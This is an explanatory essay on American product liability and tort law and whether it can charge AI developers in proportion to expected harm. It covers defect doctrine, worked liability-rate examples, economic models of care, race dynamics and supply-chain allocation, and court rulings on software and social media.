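# Product liability law for software and AI, and whether it can carry a liability rate tied to expected harm

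## How the law makes producers pay for harm, and what a liability rate is

Product liability law requires the makers and sellers of defective products to pay for the injuries those products cause. It is part of tort law, which covers wrongs even between people who have no agreement with each other. American judges developed most of it in the twentieth century, in cases about cars, soft drinks, drugs and machinery, and only recently began hearing claims about AI systems. According to Ramakrishnan's *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), ordinary negligence is the only tort liability that clearly applies to AI developers today, because no state court has clearly decided whether software is a product or a service. A proposal to charge developers in proportion to the danger they create has to build on these rules or replace them.

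### What a claimant has to prove

In a tort case, the injured person (the claimant, or in American usage the plaintiff), rather than a prosecutor, brings the case against the person or firm she blames. If she wins, the defendant pays her, not the state. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Theories of the Common Law of Torts*, she has to show that each element of her claim is more probable than not, which is a lower standard than proof beyond reasonable doubt. The usual award is compensatory damages, which is money to make good the harm she suffered. American courts sometimes add punitive damages to punish the defendant and deter others, but courts elsewhere very rarely do.

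Negligence, the tort courts hear most often, means causing harm by failing to take reasonable care. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026*, a guide for practising lawyers, lists four elements: the defendant owed the claimant a duty of care, the defendant breached it, the breach caused the injury, and the claimant suffered injury or damage.

Suppose a driver looks at her phone and hits a cyclist. She owed him a duty, since everyone must take reasonable care not to hurt other people or their property. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) stresses that this duty needs no contract and is owed to anyone foreseeably at risk. She breached it by looking at her phone. Causation may be harder to establish. If the cyclist swerved out so late that an attentive driver would have hit him too, he recovers nothing. If the driver runs a red light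 while texting but causes no damage, there is no negligence claim. Similarly, an AI developer that takes a terrible risk but causes no harm owes nobody compensation.

The standard of proof also makes damages all or nothing. A claimant who shows a 60% chance that the defendant caused her $1 million injury collects the full $1 million, but if she shows only a 40% chance, she collects nothing.

Courts judge reasonable care by what a sensible person would have done, whatever the defendant's own abilities. In the leading case, a farmer did his honest best to stop his hayrick from catching fire, but he made things worse and had to pay for his neighbour's cottages. American lawyers often express the test as the Learned Hand formula, named after a judge. *Unsettled Law* (2024), a paper on generative AI, states that a party is liable if the burden of precautions (B) is less than the likelihood of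 harm (P) times its magnitude (L), or B < P × L. For example, a company would be negligent if it left out a $5 million safeguard that would have prevented ten injuries of $1 million each. If the safeguard cost $15 million, leaving it out would be reasonable, and the ten injured people would bear their own losses.

Under strict liability those ten people would collect, because the claimant does not have to prove that anyone was careless. Courts apply it to abnormally dangerous activities, such as storing explosives in a populated area or keeping wild animals, and van der Merwe and colleagues note that judges are slow to add to the list. Product liability is also called strict, but it is less strict than the name suggests. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Introduction to Tort Law*, the claimant must show that a commercial seller sold the product, that it was already defective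 at the time, and that the defect caused her injury. She does not have to show that an engineer was careless, but for many products, proving a defect still raises the question of what was reasonable.

### Three kinds of defect

A manufacturing defect is an error in making an item that causes it to depart from its own design. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, uses a Texas case about a pickup truck with 4,100 miles on it. The owner, Tiburicio Ledesma, said that the rear axle assembly came apart and caused him to hit two parked cars. Ford said that the crash broke the assembly. A jury awarded Ledesma $215,380, but in 2007 the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge had not told the jurors that they must find a departure from Ford's specifications. Without that instruction, they might have held Ford liable for the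 design of the truck rather than for an error in making Ledesma's.

A design defect is a flaw shared by every unit in a product line. A lawn mower designed without a guard over the blade is a simple example. Most American courts would apply a risk-utility test, which asks whether a reasonable alternative design would have reduced the risk at acceptable cost. If a cheap guard would prevent finger injuries and still let the mower cut grass, the mower is defective under this test. A minority of states instead use a consumer expectations test, under which the mower is defective if it is less safe than an ordinary user expects.

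A warning defect is a failure to tell people about a danger they could not easily see. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) describes a case in which a manufacturer sold bare metal turbines and another firm later added asbestos gaskets. Workers exposed to the asbestos sued the turbine maker for not warning them. The US Supreme Court held that the turbine maker could be liable because it had reason to know what others would add.

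Liability for manufacturing defects comes closest to true strict liability, because the maker is liable for a defective unit however careful its quality control was. *Insuring Emerging Risks from AI* (Weil, Pistillo and colleagues, 2024) points out that this category fits software poorly, since the problem is seldom a faulty copy. A product claim against an AI developer would therefore normally allege a defect in design or warnings, where the tests closely resemble negligence. The difference is that the claimant has to prove only that the released product was not reasonably safe, and nothing about how the developer's staff behaved.

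### From an exploding bottle to the 1998 Restatement

In the nineteenth century, a person hurt by a product could usually sue only the seller she had dealt with, a limit called privity. Car buyers dealt with a dealership, so only the dealership could sue the manufacturer. That changed with *MacPherson v. Buick* (1916), in which Judge Benjamin Cardozo's opinion allowed an injured driver or pedestrian to sue Buick directly, though they still had to prove negligence.

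The California Supreme Court faced that difficulty in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* (1944). Gladys Escola, a waitress, was moving bottles into a refrigerator when one exploded in her hand and cut through nerves and muscle. Another employee threw the pieces away. Escola could not identify a specific careless act, so she relied on *res ipsa loquitur*, a doctrine that lets a jury infer negligence from an accident of a kind that does not ordinarily happen without it. The majority upheld the verdict in her favour. An engineer had testified that the glassmaker's tests on new bottles were "pretty near" infallible, but the bottler refilled used bottles without repeating those tests, and the judges reasoned that a practicable check would have caught the flaw.

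Justice Roger Traynor agreed with the result but not the reasoning. He wrote that if a jury may find negligence however much evidence of care the bottler presents, the court is really imposing liability without negligence and should do so openly. He wanted "absolute liability" for a manufacturer whose defective product injures someone. He argued that the manufacturer can foresee some hazards and prevent others from recurring, while the public cannot. The manufacturer can also insure against the injury and spread the cost over all its customers, while that cost might ruin the victim. And the victim can hardly know the factory well enough to trace what went wrong there. Traynor also noted that retailers already owed customers a warranty of safety regardless of fault and could then recover the money from the supplier, so manufacturers already ended up paying, but only after extra lawsuits. Geistfeld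 (2003), in *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co*, identifies Traynor's treatment of that warranty as the step that mattered, because Traynor based it on tort instead of contract and so freed it from the limits of the sales agreement.

Traynor wrote only for himself in 1944, but in 1963 he wrote for the court in *Greenman v. Yuba Power Products*, which made strict liability the law of California. The Wikipedia article on *Escola v. Coca Cola Bottling Co* quotes him declining to repeat the reasons for strict liability because judges had already given them in earlier opinions, including his own in *Escola*.

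The rule spread nationally through the American Law Institute, a private body whose Restatements summarise state law but do not bind any court. Section 402A of its Restatement (Second) of Torts, published in 1965, made a commercial seller liable for a product "in a defective condition unreasonably dangerous" to the user, even if the seller had taken all possible care and had no contract with the victim. The vast majority of states adopted it. Under the official comments, which InDret's *Defectiveness distinguished from dangerousness* reprints, a product is unreasonably dangerous if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. For example, whiskey containing a dangerous amount of fusel oil is defective, but good whiskey is not defective merely because it makes people drunk.

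The consumer expectations test works well for whiskey and cracked bottles. It works less well for claims about design, because ordinary consumers have no particular expectation about, say, how a car's frame should fold in a side collision. Clune (2024) reports that many courts found the test too vague or too hard to apply to design, and some states barred it. Courts moved to weighing a design's risks against its usefulness, and the Restatement (Third) of 1998 adopted this approach. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts* page describes the new text as superseding section 402A. Liability for manufacturing defects stayed strict, but a design became defective only if a "reasonable alternative design" could have reduced the foreseeable risks and its omission left the product not reasonably safe.

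*Restatement Third, Torts*, a commentary on the new text, traces that test to the balancing that courts had always used in negligence cases. *Constructing a Roof Before the Foundation Is Prepared* calls the design rule "a wish list from manufacturing America" and more restrictive than negligence. The complaint has some merit, since a claimant in an ordinary negligence case can point to any precaution the defendant skipped and does not have to present an alternative product design. Courts seem to be less strict than the text. Sharkey writes that they have not widely adopted the strict version of the requirement, although lawyers still dispute how many have, and that a majority apply some form of risk-utility test. Either way, a developer defending a design claim would mostly argue about whether a safer design was worth its cost.

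### Expected harm and the effective liability rate

These rules determine who pays after an injury. They also set an implicit price for risk, which can be worked out using two definitions.

Expected harm is the probability of each harm multiplied by its size, added up over all the harms a system may cause. It is the P × L of the Hand formula, extended to everything that could go wrong. The liability rate is the share of expected harm that a developer has to pay. At a rate of 1 the developer bears the whole cost of the risk it creates, which is what economists generally want, because the developer then weighs harm to strangers as it would weigh its own losses. The effective liability rate is the one that existing law produces in practice, after unproved claims, unfiled suits and insolvency:

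effective liability rate = expected payments ÷ expected harm

An imaginary AI model causes 100 ordinary injuries a year at $1 million each, or $100 million in harm. It also has a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing a $500 billion disaster, which adds $500 million in expected harm. Its total expected harm is $600 million a year. These figures were picked for easy arithmetic and are not estimates for any real system.

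Suppose that one ordinary victim in four recovers in full, so that payments to ordinary victims total $25 million. That fraction is an assumption, but shortfalls of this sort are familiar. Some victims cannot prove breach or causation, and others never sue. CALI's *A 21st-Century Overview of Tort Law* notes that many disputes never become legal ones. It also notes that the claimant's lawyer commonly takes about a third of the award and gets nothing after a loss, which gives lawyers a reason to turn away doubtful cases.

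If the developer has only $50 billion when the disaster happens, it pays a tenth of the harm and the victims bear the rest. With a 1-in-1,000 chance of the disaster each year, the developer's expected payment is $50 million a year. Lawyers call a defendant "judgment-proof" if it can't pay the damages a court could award. According to an article in Lawfare, such a firm's liability is in effect capped at its ability to pay.

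| | Expected harm per year | Expected payment per year | Effective liability rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary injuries | $100 million | $25 million | 25% |
| Disaster | $500 million | $50 million | 10% |
| Total | $600 million | $75 million | 12.5% |

The effective liability rate is 75/600, or 12.5%. The developer pays an eighth of the cost of the risk it creates.

Even that is generous, because it assumes that the disaster victims win and that courts still exist to hear their cases. *Tort law can play an important role in mitigating AI risk*, a post on the forum LessWrong, argues that most of the expected harm from AI probably lies in situations where nobody could practically enforce a damages award. In the example, the disaster accounts for five-sixths of the expected harm.

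The rate also changes as the danger grows. The Institute for Law & AI argued in its comments on the *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group* (2025) that liability "scales automatically with the risk". That is about right for ordinary injuries, because the developer's bill for them doubles when they double. But if the harm from the disaster doubles to $1 trillion, the developer still has only $50 billion to pay with. Expected harm rises to $1.1 billion a year while the expected payment stays at $75 million, so the effective rate drops below 7%.

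### Three forms a liability rate could take

People who want a higher rate may have different legal tools in mind. The most familiar is a multiplier on damages after harm occurs. A court awards the winning claimant more than she lost, to make up for harm that the developer will otherwise never pay for. In the example, 25 people a year win claims for injuries of $1 million each, and the disaster adds $50 million to the developer's expected payments. To bring those payments up to $600 million, the 25 claimants would have to collect the other $550 million, or $22 million each. Weil and colleagues propose a measure of this type when they call for wider use of punitive damages to address catastrophic risks that no insurer could cover.

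How odd a $22 million award looks depends on what one thinks tort law is for. *What is a Tort?* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) contrasts an American tradition, which treats torts as rules for discouraging harmful behaviour and spreading its costs, with the view common among judges elsewhere that tort law is closely connected to interpersonal morality. On the American account, the award is a price, and the only question is whether it is the correct one. If the point is to put right a wrong between two people, the claimant collects $21 million for harm she never suffered.

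Under probability-based recovery, claimants recover a share of their loss equal to the probability that the defendant caused it. For a $1 million loss, a claimant who can show a 40% chance collects $400,000 instead of nothing, and one who can show a 60% chance collects $600,000 instead of the full amount. A bolder version would let people exposed to a danger claim for the risk itself, even if they haven't been injured. In the example, everyone in the path of the disaster would share $500 million a year for as long as the developer kept running the risk.

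An ex ante charge is a payment for creating risk, such as an insurance premium, a levy or a tax. It is due whether or not harm follows, so it doesn't depend on a victim suing. A levy that replaced tort liability altogether would cost the developer in the example $600 million a year, which a firm with $50 billion could pay, although it could never pay a $500 billion judgment. Compulsory insurance, which Weil and colleagues recommend for certain AI applications, would charge for only part of the risk. Insurers set premiums by what they might have to pay out, so the premium for a policy with a $50 billion limit would reflect only the first $50 billion of a $500 billion disaster. Whoever sets a levy on the full risk has to estimate the 1 in 1,000 chance of disaster before anything has gone wrong, whereas no one in *Escola* needed such an estimate because the bottle had already exploded.

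## The economic case for making developers pay in proportion to expected harm

Economists call the harm a business does to outsiders without paying for it an externality. A factory that pays for its coal but not for the soot on its neighbours' washing will burn too much coal, and the usual economic remedy is to charge it for the damage. *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema magazine, proposes the same remedy for AI: "Make AI companies pay for the harm they cause."

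Unlike a ban, charging developers for expected harm lets an AI system stay on the market if it does more good than harm, because its developer can raise prices to cover the charge. If the system does not do more good than harm, the developer has a reason to fix or withdraw it. The government does not have to decide which safeguards are worth having, because the developer, which usually knows the system best, can compare the cost of each safeguard with the injuries it would prevent.

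### How much care a firm takes

Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out the standard derivation. A firm spends x on precautions. The probability of an accident, p(x), falls as x rises, though each extra dollar buys a smaller reduction than the one before. An accident does harm h. The total cost to society is therefore

x + p(x)h

and the best level of spending, x*, is the one at which the last dollar of precaution prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm. Under strict liability the firm pays for its own precautions and also pays h whenever an accident happens. Its expected cost is the same expression, so it chooses x* out of self-interest.

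The developer in the running example causes $600 million of expected harm a year. Suppose it could buy a testing programme for $60 million a year, which would cut every kind of harm by a third. It could then add a monitoring programme for another $150 million, which would cut the remaining harm by a quarter.

| Safety spending per year | Expected harm | Developer's total cost at a liability rate of 1 | Developer's total cost at a rate of 12.5% |
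|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $600 million | $600 million | $75 million |
| Testing ($60 million) | $400 million | $460 million | $110 million |
| Testing and monitoring ($210 million) | $300 million | $510 million | $247.5 million |

Testing costs $60 million and prevents $200 million of harm, while monitoring costs more than the $100 million of harm it prevents. A developer that pays for all the harm it causes buys testing but not monitoring, which is also the best outcome for society. At the effective rate of 12.5%, testing would save the developer only $25 million in payments, so the developer buys neither. In general, a developer at that rate stops spending on safety once another dollar prevents less than $8 of harm.

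A negligence rule can produce the same level of care. If courts treat testing as the standard, and every victim of a careless developer sues and collects, a developer that skips testing faces a $600 million bill, while one that tests spends $60 million and owes no damages. Shavell shows that both rules lead to x* if the court sets the standard correctly.

Under strict liability, a court needs to observe only the harm, while under negligence it must also work out the best level of care and find out how much care the firm took. Shavell notes that under negligence, firms will neglect any precaution that courts can't observe, and his example is how often a driver checks the mirror. An example for an AI developer might be how hard its staff tried to explain a strange test result. Strict liability would still reward that effort, because the developer would pay for fewer injuries. It loses some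 of this advantage when the rate has to cover a disaster that hasn't happened yet, because someone then has to estimate the risk.

### How much of the activity it undertakes

Careful driving still kills people, so the number of miles matters as well as the care taken on each one. Shavell adds an activity level, z, the number of times a firm does the risky thing, and a benefit b(z) that the firm gets from it. Society wants to maximise

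b(z) − z(x + p(x)h)

A strictly liable firm maximises the same quantity. A firm under a negligence rule takes due care, escapes liability, and maximises b(z) − zx* instead. It ignores the harm that remains despite due care, so it engages in too much of the activity.

Suppose the developer has bought the testing programme and serves ten markets of equal size. Each market costs it $6 million in testing and causes $40 million of expected harm. Before those costs, the least profitable market earns $10 million a year, the next $20 million, and so on up to $100 million. Under negligence, the developer serves all ten, since even the least profitable earns more than the $6 million testing cost. At a liability rate of 1, it must also pay for the expected harm, so it leaves the four markets that earn less than $46 million. Those four earned $100 million and cost $184 million in testing and harm, so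 leaving them makes society $84 million better off.

This counts only what the developer earns. If customers or the public gain much more than they pay for, a liability rate of 1 (full liability) would drive the developer out of some markets worth serving, so full liability is not always best, even in theory. *Staged Access and Liability for Dual-Use Artificial Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) models a developer that can delay wide release so that preparation takes place while attackers have no access. In the paper's main case, full liability is optimal if that window is long enough, but the cost of the delay can favour a shorter window with only partial liability.

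Shavell also assumes that expected harm rises in proportion to activity. This is probably true of ordinary injuries but may not be true of a disaster. If one release creates most of the danger, withdrawing from four of ten markets won't remove 40% of it. The main decision is then whether to release the model at all, and a developer with $550 million in earnings and $460 million in testing costs and expected harm would still release it.

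Victims who expect full compensation have less reason to be careful, so courts can deny or reduce damages to claimants who were careless. This restores victims' incentive to take care, but not their incentive to limit how often they expose themselves to the risk, because careful victims are compensated however often they do so. Shavell shows that no liability rule based only on the two sides' care leads both to choose the right levels of care and activity. Making injurers pay the state for the harm while victims bear their own losses would achieve this, but it would be hard to defend to the victims. The problem matters less for AI disasters, since bystanders can do little to avoid them. Shavell's analysis favours strict liability where controlling the injurer's activity matters more than controlling the victim's.

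### The multiplier for harm that never reaches court

All of this assumes that the firm pays whenever it causes harm. In the running example only one ordinary victim in four collects. Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, argue that damages should ordinarily exceed the harm if, and only if, the injurer has a significant chance of escaping liability. Let q be the probability that a court makes the firm pay, and D the damages when it does. The firm's expected payment for each injury is qD. To make that equal to the harm h, the court has to set

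D = h ÷ q

If only one in four victims collects damages, each one who does should collect four times her loss. The extra money accounts for the three victims who got nothing, not for how badly the developer behaved. If every victim collected, the multiplier would be 1.

A multiplier of 4 makes the developer pay for all the ordinary harm it causes, since 25 claimants collect $4 million each, or $100 million in total. But ordinary injuries are only a sixth of the expected harm. The expected payment for the disaster stays at $50 million, because claimants can't collect a larger judgment from a developer that has already run out of money. Total expected payments rise to $150 million, against $600 million in expected harm, so the effective liability rate rises from 12.5% to only 25%.

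Reaching a rate of 1 through ordinary cases alone would require the $22 million awards calculated earlier, each 22 times the claimant's loss. Constitutional limits on punitive damages would make awards that large hard to win in an American court. Larger awards would also bring more claims, because many lawyers who would turn down a doubtful claim worth $1 million would take one worth $22 million. If the number of successful claims doubled to 50, the developer would pay $1.15 billion, nearly twice the expected harm, and the court would have to recalculate the multiplier.

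Even when the developer's total expected liability is correct, it may invest in the wrong precautions. Preventing one ordinary injury avoids $1 million of harm but saves the developer $5.5 million, because it had a one-in-four chance of paying $22 million. Halving the chance of the disaster avoids $250 million of expected harm but saves the developer only $25 million. The developer would therefore spend too much on preventing ordinary injuries and too little on preventing the disaster. The 22-times multiplier works well only for precautions that reduce both risks together, as the testing programme does.

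### AI products with an extreme risk

*Product Safety in the Age of AI* (Chen and Hua, 2024) presents an economic model of a product that can cause both ordinary and extreme harm. A firm sells a product that partly runs itself, such as a self-driving car. The firm chooses how much autonomy to give the AI and can spend on research to make it safer. The AI, like a human user, can make mistakes that injure third parties. It may also create a risk of social harm so large that making the firm pay in full is impractical.

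A firm that cannot be charged directly for extreme risks may give its AI too much autonomy. Chen and Hua find that raising liability for ordinary losses above the actual harm can reduce this excess and leave society better off, even when it discourages research. This justifies a damages multiplier for a different reason than Polinsky and Shavell's. A court might set damages above the harm in an ordinary crash even if every crash victim sues and wins, because the extra damages make up for the missing liability for extreme risks.

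How well this works depends on which risks the research reduces. A well-designed liability rule can produce both the right amount of autonomy and the right amount of research if the research makes the AI safer in general, but no liability rule is fully efficient if the research targets the extreme risk specifically. The running example suggests why. A project that halved the chance of the disaster but didn't reduce ordinary injuries would be worth $250 million a year to society. The developer would save only $25 million, whether courts multiplied ordinary damages by 4 or by 22.

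A court could fix that incentive by recalculating the multiplier after the research succeeded. Total expected harm would have fallen to $350 million, so damages of 13 times the loss would be enough, and the developer would save the full $250 million. But the court would have to know that the chance of disaster had halved, and it couldn't learn that from an ordinary injury. In the *Economic Journal* version of their paper, Chen and Hua conclude that regulation limiting the extreme risk can do better than liability when research is targeted.

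### Whether liability can slow a race

A developer that pauses for safety may lose to a rival that doesn't. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, models two rivals racing to deploy artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do all human cognitive work. Deployment costs I. With probability π the system is safe and the first to deploy wins a prize V. Otherwise there is a catastrophe that costs each rival D. If the loser gets no share of the prize, the expected payoffs are:

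Deploying first: πV − (1 − π)D − I

Coming second: −(1 − π)D

The catastrophe appears in both lines and cancels out. Deploying first is better whenever πV is greater than I, however large D may be.

Suppose the prize is $100 billion, deployment costs $40 billion, the chance of safety is 80%, and a catastrophe would cost each rival $250 billion. Deploying first has an expected value of minus $10 billion. Coming second has an expected value of minus $50 billion, because a catastrophe caused by its rival would do a developer just as much damage. So each rival rushes to deploy even though it expects to lose money. Tan calls this range of cases the "suicide region". The result assumes that the rival will deploy if the developer waits. If each could trust the other to hold off, both would get zero, which is better than losing $10 billion.

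Tan then adds a private liability that only the deploying side pays. When it reaches 2D, the developer deploys only if doing so benefits the two rivals combined. The model has only two parties and each loses D, so 2D equals the total harm and is a liability rate of 1, with no punitive element. In the example, the liability would be $500 billion with a 20% chance of falling due, which takes another $100 billion off the value of deploying first and makes waiting the better choice for both.

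Tan accepts that nobody could pay 2D if D means global ruin, but argues that a smaller liability would still deter some deployments. Developers also have to pay before the catastrophe, since afterwards there may be no one to collect the money. Tan therefore proposes that developers deposit money in advance and forfeit it if they deploy without an independent safety certificate, even if no harm results.

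The formula doesn't quite match the proposal. Under the formula, the developer pays only if the system turns out to be unsafe, while under the proposal, a developer that deploys without a certificate always loses the deposit. Because that loss is certain, the deposit can be much smaller. In the example, losing $100 billion for certain would deter as well as a 20% chance of paying $500 billion. A deposit of $100 billion would equal the expected harm and work much like an ex ante charge. It still wouldn't deter a developer that sees second place as the loss of all power and would pay almost any sum to avoid it, which is why Tan also wants the winner to share the prize.

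### Who in the chain should pay

Most AI products involve several firms. One trains a model, another builds an app on it, and a hospital or bank uses the app. According to an argument that began with the economist Ronald Coase in 1960, it may not matter which of them is held liable. Suppose sparks from a railway burn $100,000 of a farmer's crops each year. The railway could fit spark guards for $50,000, or the farmer could switch to clover, which burns less easily, for $20,000. If the railway is liable, it offers the farmer a little over $20,000 to plant clover. If the farmer bears the loss, he plants clover anyway. Either rule leads to the cheapest precaution, and the choice between them affects only who bears the cost.

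Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, reaches a similar result for AI suppliers. In the paper, one provider sells access to a language model to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The provider decides how much to spend on safety and negotiates a fee with each agency, and the agencies can also do safety work. At first, only the agencies pay for accidents, such as a chatbot giving customers bad legal advice about cancellations. In an extension, Tsoy moves part of that liability to the provider and lets the two sides bargain over the agency's safety work along with the fee. The provider then raises its fees to cover the new cost, and safety spending and profits do not change.

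Adding new liability, rather than dividing up existing liability, has two opposing effects on safety spending in this model. Each accident costs more, so safety work saves more money. But everyone's profits fall, the agencies sell less, and there is less to gain from making the product safer. Safety spending rises if extra training can remove most of the accident costs, and falls if most of those costs would remain. Tsoy leaves out catastrophic risks, so the model covers only the ordinary part of the running example. For that part, the model implies that moving the $25 million in payments from one firm to another would not raise the liability rate, and that the firms in the chain would have to pay more than $25 million in total to raise it.

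Even here, bargaining may leave the provider spending too little on safety. A safer model benefits all the agencies, and together they might pay for more safety than they get. But each negotiates separately, and the provider captures only part of the gain.

Real negotiations are harder still. Li, Faure and Havu (2022), in *Liability Rules for AI-Related Harm*, point out that bargaining allocates risk well only when transaction costs are low and everyone knows what affects the risk, and that firms in an AI supply chain differ widely in what they know. Tsalidis (2026), in a model bill for the Future of Life Institute, a group that campaigns on AI risk, asserts that developers routinely use contracts to push liability onto businesses with limited ability to test the model or prevent harm. A business that can't tell a safe model from a dangerous one can't demand a lower price for the dangerous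 one. Li and colleagues also note that some victims have no contract with anyone in the chain. A pedestrian, for example, cannot negotiate in advance with every company whose software might cause a car to hit her.

When bargaining fails, the usual advice is to put liability on the cheapest avoider, the party that can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. In 2019 an expert group advising the European Commission recommended that losses from new digital technologies fall on whoever can avoid or insure against them most cheaply. For flaws in the model itself, that will often be the developer, who can change a design once, whereas millions of users would have to be careful every time, and some won't be. Similarly, about a century ago, American workers' compensation laws made employers pay for factory injuries regardless of fault. Employers put guards on machines and enforced safety rules that workers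 had often resisted, and accidents became rarer, although other things also changed in those decades.

The advice is less clear when several parties can help prevent an accident. Shavell notes that the idea of a single cheapest avoider assumes that either side could prevent the accident alone. A hospital can check an AI system's recommendations and the developer can make them more accurate, and it may be best for both to do so. De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026), in *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, ask whether the developer or the operator should pay when an AI system produces false information. They find that operator liability can be desirable only if it leads the operator to monitor the system, and that the best arrangement may change as the technology improves.

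Sometimes no party can do much to reduce a risk or insure against it. In *Enterprise Liability for (Some) AI*, Logue (2026) asks who can reduce the risk that remains and who can insure it, and concludes that AI financial advisers should not have to cover their clients' market losses. The advisers can't prevent a crash, and a crash hits so many clients at once that no insurer could spread the cost.

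Coase's argument also holds only if everyone can pay. *Liability regimes for AI* (Erdil, 2024) compares two ways of assigning liability for a school shooting. If the gun shop is liable, it can require buyers to carry insurance, and insurers can charge risky customers more or turn them away. The shooter still faces a deterrent because the shop passes the cost on. If only the shooter is liable, the threat of damages does little to deter him because he usually has little money. The shop bears none of the cost, so it has no reason to protect its stock from thieves any better than a laptop shop would.

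The same thing can happen with AI. Suppose a start-up with $2 million builds a medical-advice app on a large developer's model, and a flaw in the model causes $50 million of harm. If only the start-up is liable, the victims collect $2 million and the developer has little reason to fix the flaw. If the developer is also liable, it has reason to fix the model, require its customers to carry insurance, or refuse to supply a medical app to a firm that couldn't pay for the harm it might cause.

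## The view that AI systems are products and product liability already fits them

Whether the victims of that medical app could sue the large developer as well as the start-up depends partly on whether courts treat the model as a product. Catherine Sharkey, a law professor at New York University, argues that they should, and that they can do so without new legislation. Judges extended the law to cover cars and then mass-produced goods, and she sees AI as the next technology in that series.

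### Sharkey's case

A claimant who alleges a defect can show the jury how the released system behaves, and doesn't have to prove what went wrong inside the company. Sharkey thinks this suits AI because developers' practices are often opaque. The advantage is probably smaller in practice, because a claimant who argues that a safer design was available will want the developer's test results to prove it, so her lawyers will still have to demand internal documents.

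Sharkey also argues that courts should look for the party that could avoid the harm at the lowest cost, often the maker, instead of arguing over what counts as a product. A Florida court took nearly this approach in *Brookes v. Lyft*. A Lyft driver hit a pedestrian, who claimed that the app was dangerous because drivers had to look away from the road to respond to its prompts. The court treated the app as a product, largely because Lyft was in the best position to control the risk.

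The same reasoning applies to firms further up the supply chain. California's highest court has held that component suppliers can be strictly liable like the maker of the finished product, partly because a supplier may be the only firm the victim can reach. If courts treated the model as a defective component, victims of the medical app could seek their $50 million from the model's developer instead of sharing the start-up's $2 million.

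Lawsuits also produce information. Drug companies run clinical trials before a launch, but some side effects appear only after a much larger and more varied population takes the drug. The risk of a lawsuit gives the company a reason to look for those effects, and regulators can then act on what it finds. Sharkey (2024), in *A Products Liability Framework for AI*, draws a similar lesson from fracking. Regulators at first knew too little about its danger to groundwater to write good rules, and lawsuits could help provide the missing information. But this works best for harm that happens often, because lawsuits would reveal little about a 1-in-1,000 disaster until it had happened.

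Some critics object that AI systems keep learning after release, so a court has no fixed product to judge. Sharkey answers that drug makers already have to monitor their products after sale and warn of new dangers. An AI developer likewise could not test a model once and then ignore what users later discovered. A chatbot that runs on the developer's own computers is arguably an easier case than a drug, since the developer can quickly change it for every user.

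### Why software makers rarely faced product claims

Courts apply strict liability to products but not to services. People who sell professional judgement are normally liable only if they were careless, because judges did not want a competent doctor or accountant to pay for every bad result. Software fits neither category neatly. It isn't a physical object, but a program that millions of people download isn't much like individual advice.

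Courts faced this problem with books before software. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), people who had relied on *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* while foraging became severely ill and sued the publisher. A federal appeals court rejected their product liability claim, reasoning that the printed book might be a product but the ideas in it were not. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the judges said the mushroom guide was more like a book about how to use a chart. Later courts rejected similar claims over travel guides, nursing textbooks and diet books. Sharkey notes that an AI system has since put someone in hospital by misidentifying a poisonous mushroom. It is hard to say whether its answer was more like a chart or a book.

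The Restatement (Third) defines a product as tangible personal property that a business distributes for use or consumption, but it leaves room for similar things, such as electricity. If the definition gives no clear answer, judges consider the reasons for strict liability. One court decided that scuba lessons in Hawaii were not a product because the operator marketed them to a small group, not the general public. Another treated navigation charts as products because every buyer received the same mass-produced chart. By this reasoning, off-the-shelf software is a product and custom software is a service. Sharkey suggests that the public version of ChatGPT resembles a product, while an AI agent tuned to imitate one law firm's work may be more like a service.

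Licence terms discouraged claims as well. Software customers usually agree to a licence that caps the seller's liability, often at the purchase price. Such a term can defeat a claim by a business that lost its data. Courts are much less willing to enforce it against a physically injured consumer, and it cannot bind a bystander who never agreed to it.

The economic loss rule is a larger obstacle because it limits product liability to injuries and damage to property other than the product itself, excluding purely financial loss. If a faulty trading program loses a bank $10 million, the bank has to rely on its contract with the seller. The same rule would block a product claim over bad tax advice from a chatbot. Product liability also normally excludes damage to reputation. The activist Robby Starbuck brought a defamation claim over false accusations by Google's chatbot, and Claims Journal (2026)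 reports that a Delaware judge let it proceed in July 2026.

### Rulings on social media and ride-hailing apps

Suits over social media forced courts to decide how far product liability law extends. Sharkey cites a count of 186 federal complaints involving the major platforms between 2016 and early 2023, 179 of them in the last twelve months of that period. Many claimants alleged that the platforms' design had made children addicted.

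In 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California handling many of these suits together, considered each disputed feature separately rather than deciding whether a whole platform is a product. She asked whether the feature resembled a physical product or was closer to ideas and expression. The design claims she let go ahead included those over missing parental controls and screen-time limits.

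A California state judge hearing a parallel group of suits came to the opposite conclusion. *The platform is the product*, a SCOCAblog essay that favours product liability for social media, recounts the judge's reasons. The judge thought neither defect test would work because platforms are intangible and each user experiences them differently. The judge compared applying product law here to forcing a "four-dimensional peg" into a three-dimensional hole, and thought negligence was flexible enough to handle the claims. SCOCAblog replies that a hammer is a product whether its owner builds a house or hangs a picture, and that the software selecting posts is the same for everyone even though people see different posts.

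One of the state suits, *K.G.M. v. Meta*, reached a jury in March 2026. The jurors found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing addictive features, although the judge had dismissed the product liability claims. Claimants can evidently win a case about software design without calling the software a product. But they had to prove negligence, and one verdict does not show how often others will be able to prove it.

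Elsewhere, results vary by court. In *Neville v. Snap*, families whose children died from fentanyl bought through Snapchat brought product claims, and the judge refused to dismiss them, calling the choice between product and service a "false dichotomy". SCOCAblog reports that two California courts treated the Uber app as part of a transport service, while a federal court applying California law treated it as a product.

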